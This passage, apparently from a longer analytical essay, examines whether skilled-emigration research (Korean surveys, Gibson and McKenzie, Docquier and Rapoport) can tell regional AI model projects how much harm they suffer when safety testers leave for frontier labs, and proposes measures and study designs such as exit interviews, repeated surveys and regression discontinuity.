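Other answers in the same survey make pay look less dominant. When the Bank asked what Korea should do first to advance science and technology, 39.4 percent chose a better research environment and 28.8 percent chose higher pay. The Bank also estimated that being satisfied, rather than having average satisfaction, was associated with a lower probability of moving abroad, by 5.4 percentage points for job security, 4.0 for income and 3.6 for promotion prospects. These associations may not show what causes people to leave, because someone who has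 already decided to go may rate everything about the current job lower. The Asia Business Daily reports that senior scholars whom the Bank interviewed wanted control over hiring and research money as well as higher pay.

Gibson and McKenzie (2011), in *Eight Questions about Brain Drain*, found a different order of motives among the top school graduates of New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and Tonga. Extra income influenced them less than family, lifestyle, and the chance to do research and work with leading people in their profession. A safety researcher could resemble either group, or could care most about which employer takes safety seriously, which a general survey is unlikely to list as an answer.

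The Korea Times' *Korean researchers seek opportunities overseas despite record funding* (2026) describes a survey of 1,244 employees of Korea's public research institutes, in which 83.4 percent named low pay as a reason researchers leave. But the respondents still worked at the institutes, so their answers are weak evidence about why others had left.

### How far is considering a move from making one?

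Surveys that seem to measure the same wish to leave produce very different numbers:

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering staff in Korea, 2025 | Considering a move abroad within three years | 42.9% |
| The same people | Concrete plans | 5.9% |
| New PhDs in natural sciences, 2025 | Planning to go abroad | 17.7% |
| New PhDs in engineering, 2025 | Planning to go abroad | 11.5% |
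| Staff of Korea's financial regulator, 2026 | Would consider quitting if the office left Seoul | 85.6% |

Someone considering a move may only be reading job advertisements. Planning a move usually involves applications, and moving requires an offer, a visa and often a family's agreement. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the 5.9 percent with concrete plans are part of the 42.9 percent considering a move. If they are, only about one in seven of those considering a move had such plans.

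If the Bank's rates applied to a team of 24, ten people would be considering a move and one or two would be planning it. If the team moved abroad at the same rate as Korea's AI workers did in 2024, it would lose about one person at most in three years. The two rates describe different groups, but comparing them suggests that concrete plans predict departures much better than general interest does. More people can still leave than had planned to, since someone with no thought of leaving can receive an offer and be gone within two months.

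The last row of the table is an extreme case. Park (2026), in *85% of staff consider quitting if FSS moves out of Seoul*, reports that the staff union collected the answers while warning against the relocation, so respondents had a reason to sound determined. About 107 people a year left the regulator from 2022 to 2025. The 85% figure is consistent with that because it concerns a move that has not happened, but it is a poor basis for forecasting how many people will leave each year.

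Reports of the Bank's survey give different figures for younger staff. Asia Business Daily gives 70 percent for people in their 20s and 30s combined, while 黎 gives 72.4 percent for those in their 20s, 61.1 percent for those in their 30s and 62.1 percent for the two groups combined. The 70 percent would be right only if nearly 80 percent of the under-40s were in their 20s, which is unlikely among people with advanced degrees.

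The figures for new PhDs come from a Korean government research institute's study of 70,167 people who graduated between 2018 and 2025, described in *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea* (Yoon, 2026). Most of those planning to leave wanted a postdoctoral post, which is normally temporary. But the share going abroad for a job rose from 6.1 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2025, and these people may be less likely to come back.

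### What would they have done without the regional job?

A career record cannot show what someone would have done without the project. Suppose two testers leave a project for the same lab after two years. One had turned down an offer from that lab to join the project and would otherwise have started there two years earlier. The other had been a web developer who learned safety testing on the job and might never have entered the field without the project. Both appear in a career record as identical losses, although the project delayed the first tester's move to the lab and trained the second as a safety researcher.

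Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what a researcher would have done without the project. A project can get closer by asking new staff which other offers they had and what they would have done if it had rejected them. Their answers are more reliable on the first day than two years later, when people tend to describe their careers as more deliberate than they were. The project can also look at what rejected applicants did next, because some of them were similar to the people it hired.

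### What happens after the move?

When former staff describe their new jobs, it helps to ask which languages the work covers. People in Cambodia may still benefit if a former SEA-LION tester now tests a frontier model in Khmer, but probably much less if the tester works only in English.

Former staff may also keep helping the project. A tester might spend an hour a month explaining old test data to a successor, and no career record would show it. Joint papers reveal some of these ties, but it is better to ask the remaining staff whom they turned to for help in the past month. Gibson and McKenzie found that skilled emigrants from four small or poor countries mostly sent home information about study and jobs abroad, and few advised companies or governments in their home countries. Lab employees may share even less because of confidentiality agreements.

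People who come back seem to pass on more. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), cites a study in which the return of a US-trained African scientist raised publication output by 12 percent among colleagues who had stayed. A model team might benefit similarly if someone returned from a lab with experience of testing stronger models, though publications are a poor measure of that benefit.

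When a researcher leaves, it is not yet known whether they will return. One may have a two-year contract abroad and a job waiting at home, while a colleague who leaves the same week has sold their house. The contract's end date and any return agreement are useful evidence. A stated wish to return is weaker evidence, as is a stated wish to leave. The only way to find out whether someone returned is to check again after several years.

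### Who was never hired?

A retention rate covers only people who accepted a job. Suppose two projects each offer ten safety posts. At the first, all ten candidates accept and three leave within two years. At the second, four accept and all stay. The second has 100 percent retention but only four safety researchers, compared with seven at the first.

Career records omit people who chose not to join, and such refusals could be a serious problem for public employers. In the survey of Korean research institutes, 87.5 percent named low pay as a deterrent to joining, slightly more than named it as a reason to leave. Records of declined offers and of how long posts stay vacant would show how often this happens, but they would leave out people who never applied. A study could include those people by starting with everyone who completed a relevant degree, as Gibson and McKenzie did when they surveyed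 top school graduates wherever they later lived.

### Does emigration harm the country people leave?

Economists have changed their minds more than once about how skilled emigration affects the country of origin. *Globalization, brain drain and development* (Docquier and Rapoport, 2011) describes three waves of work. In the late 1960s, most papers concluded that the effect was roughly neutral. In the 1970s, Jagdish Bhagwati and others built models in which the people left behind lose, partly because emigrants no longer pay the taxes that would have covered their education. Since the late 1990s, economists have mostly tried to establish when the effect is positive and when it is negative.

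The argument that emigration harms the home country is easiest to see in training costs. Asia Business Daily's *"The More Capable, the More They Leave"... Korea's AI Talent Outflow Worsens* reports a Korean business group's estimate that the country loses more than 500 million won (roughly $350,000) in taxes and education costs for each professional who leaves. Such estimates depend on what the person would have earned at home. Gibson and McKenzie criticise a similar estimate for India because it assumes emigrants would have become just as skilled if they had stayed.

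There is also evidence that emigration damages the home economy. Batista and colleagues report that productivity fell by 6 percent in Eastern European home markets as educated workers left for other parts of the EU, although the effect faded as companies adjusted. In Italy, a large rise in emigration among young, skilled people after a recession reduced the creation of new companies by 4.8 percent.

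The opposing case is that people who leave send money and knowledge home, and that some of them return. The chance of a job abroad may also lead more people to learn a skill, many of whom will never leave. The best-known example of this is nursing in the Philippines. Between 2000 and 2006, when the United States expanded its visas for nurses, 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there, while 113,775 new nurses qualified in the Philippines. Some of them would have trained anyway, but a study of the visa change estimated that it produced nine new nurses for each additional one who left.

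Opinion on brain drain has become more favourable. The original version of IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries*, a summary for policymakers, stated that brain drain produces many more losers than winners. The updated version concludes that many developing countries gain from it.

The incentive argument is weaker for regional model projects. The updated summary reports that the effect on education fades or disappears in richer countries, a group that includes South Korea, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE. The effect is more likely in India. Gibson and McKenzie add that the number of people trained cannot rise if the number of places is fixed, as in a country with one medical school. A model project with ten safety posts has the same limit. The prospect of a lab job may attract better applicants, but the project cannot train 15 people without money for five more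 posts.

If 30 percent of trained people leave, the number trained has to rise by 43 percent to keep the same number at home (0.3 ÷ 0.7). Universities might manage that by opening new courses, but a single team probably could not.

### What would decide it for a team of ten?

Suppose three of a project's ten safety researchers leave for labs after a year. Each post then stays empty for six months, and each replacement gets half as much done in their first six months. Whether the project is worse off over two years depends on who would have taken those three posts if labs had not been hiring.

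| Work in the three posts over two years | Others would have taken the jobs and stayed | Nobody else wanted two of the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| If labs were not hiring | 72 months | 24 months |
| With three departures to labs | 45 months | 39 months |
| Difference | −27 months | +15 months |

In the left-hand column, the project lost three people early. In the right-hand column, two of the three joined only because the job could lead to a lab. Those two each did a year's work in a post that would otherwise have been empty, and nobody replaced them.

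Help from former staff matters much less here. If all three gave a day a month for the rest of the period, they would add less than two months of work. Someone returning could matter more, but probably not within two years. So the most important fact to collect is why people took the job, and the next is how quickly the project can replace them, neither of which can be learned from national studies of emigration.

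### Why doesn't a departure rate measure harm to safety?

In one team of ten, five people who test in English leave, and the project replaces each of them within three months. In another team of ten, the only Khmer speaker leaves and the post stays empty for a year. The first team has a departure rate of 50 percent and loses up to 15 months of work, but it can still run all its tests, some of them late. The second has a departure rate of 10 percent and loses 12 months of work, but it may release a model that nobody has checked properly in Khmer.

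A better measure would record, for each language and danger the project needs to test, how long it had nobody who could test it. It would also help to record whether the project released a model during that time. This requires an honest list of who can test what, which a team of ten could draw up in an afternoon.

The effect on safety elsewhere is harder to estimate. In an invented example, a researcher working on a regional model with 200,000 users prevents five harmful replies a month for every 1,000 users, or 1,000 in total. At a frontier lab with 20 million users in the same language, the researcher prevents only one a month for every 10,000 users, but that adds up to 2,000, so the move seems to double the researcher's influence.

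But if the lab would otherwise have hired someone 90 percent as effective, the researcher prevents only 200 more harmful replies a month than that person would have. If the regional project can't find a replacement, the 1,000 harmful replies a month that the researcher prevented there are no longer prevented, and the move makes users less safe overall. If the project finds a good replacement and the lab had no other suitable candidate, the move makes users safer. A departure rate doesn't show how many harmful replies a researcher prevents or who else either employer could have hired.

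The answer also depends on whose safety counts. Estimates of how emigration affects income similarly depend on who is counted. According to IZA World of Labor, selective emigration raises average income by about 5 percent among people living in low-income countries, but by about 35 percent among everyone born there, wherever they live. A government that paid for a national model may reasonably care more about its own users than about a frontier lab's, but it should make that choice openly.

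### How could a study find out?

Exit interviews are the way to learn about researchers' motives that takes the least work. For a team that loses three people in two years, arranging, holding and analysing the interviews might take a few days. Their main weakness is a lack of candour, because someone who needs a reference may blame pay and not mention a bad manager. An outside interviewer helps, and so does a second conversation six months later.

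Interviewing only people who leave can also mislead. If three researchers leave and all complain about a shortage of computing power, the shortage may look like the cause, but the seven who stayed may complain about it just as much. The project should ask those who stayed the same questions.

**Repeated surveys** of the same people connect their intentions with later moves, which the Bank of Korea's single survey could not do. Every six months, staff and former staff would report whether they had considered leaving, applied elsewhere, received an offer or accepted one. They would also report what they work on and whether they still help former colleagues. With 24 people and 15 minutes per survey, three years of surveys would take respondents about 36 hours in total. Someone would also need to remind those who don't reply.

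The MATS surveys suggest that people who leave are likely to stop answering surveys. Staff may not admit to a job search if their employer can see the answers, so an outside organisation should hold them. Small numbers also make estimates imprecise. If ten people consider leaving and one goes, the estimated share who act on the idea is 10 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 2 to 40 percent.

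**Comparing applicants near the cut-off** is the best of the three for estimating what difference the job made. A project ranks its applicants and hires down to a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it should be similar, apart from the job offer. If more of those just above it are doing safety work three years later, the offer is a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Batista and colleagues note that it fails if something else changes at the cut-off or if people manipulate their position, for instance when a manager moves a favourite up the list.

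The design needs far more applicants than one small team has. Suppose a project compares the last five people who received offers with the first five who did not, and three in the first group and one in the second still do safety work. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 40 percent, a study would need nearly 100 people in each group. Few projects could provide that many, but several could combine their applicants, or a large fellowship could run the study.

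Keeping in touch with rejected applicants takes years of work, and many will have little reason to reply. They also have to agree to take part, preferably when they apply. The comparison between accepted and rejected applicants would have to include people who declined an offer, since leaving them out would make the two groups less alike. The result would describe people near the cut-off and might not apply to an outstanding candidate who would have found safety work anyway.

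A project with more good applicants than posts could draw lots among those it ranks equally. Researchers have used a visa lottery in Bangladesh to compare the families of winners with those of losers. Random selection removes the worry about manipulation and costs almost nothing. But managers may refuse to leave a hiring decision to chance, and a team of ten would need many rounds of hiring to learn much.
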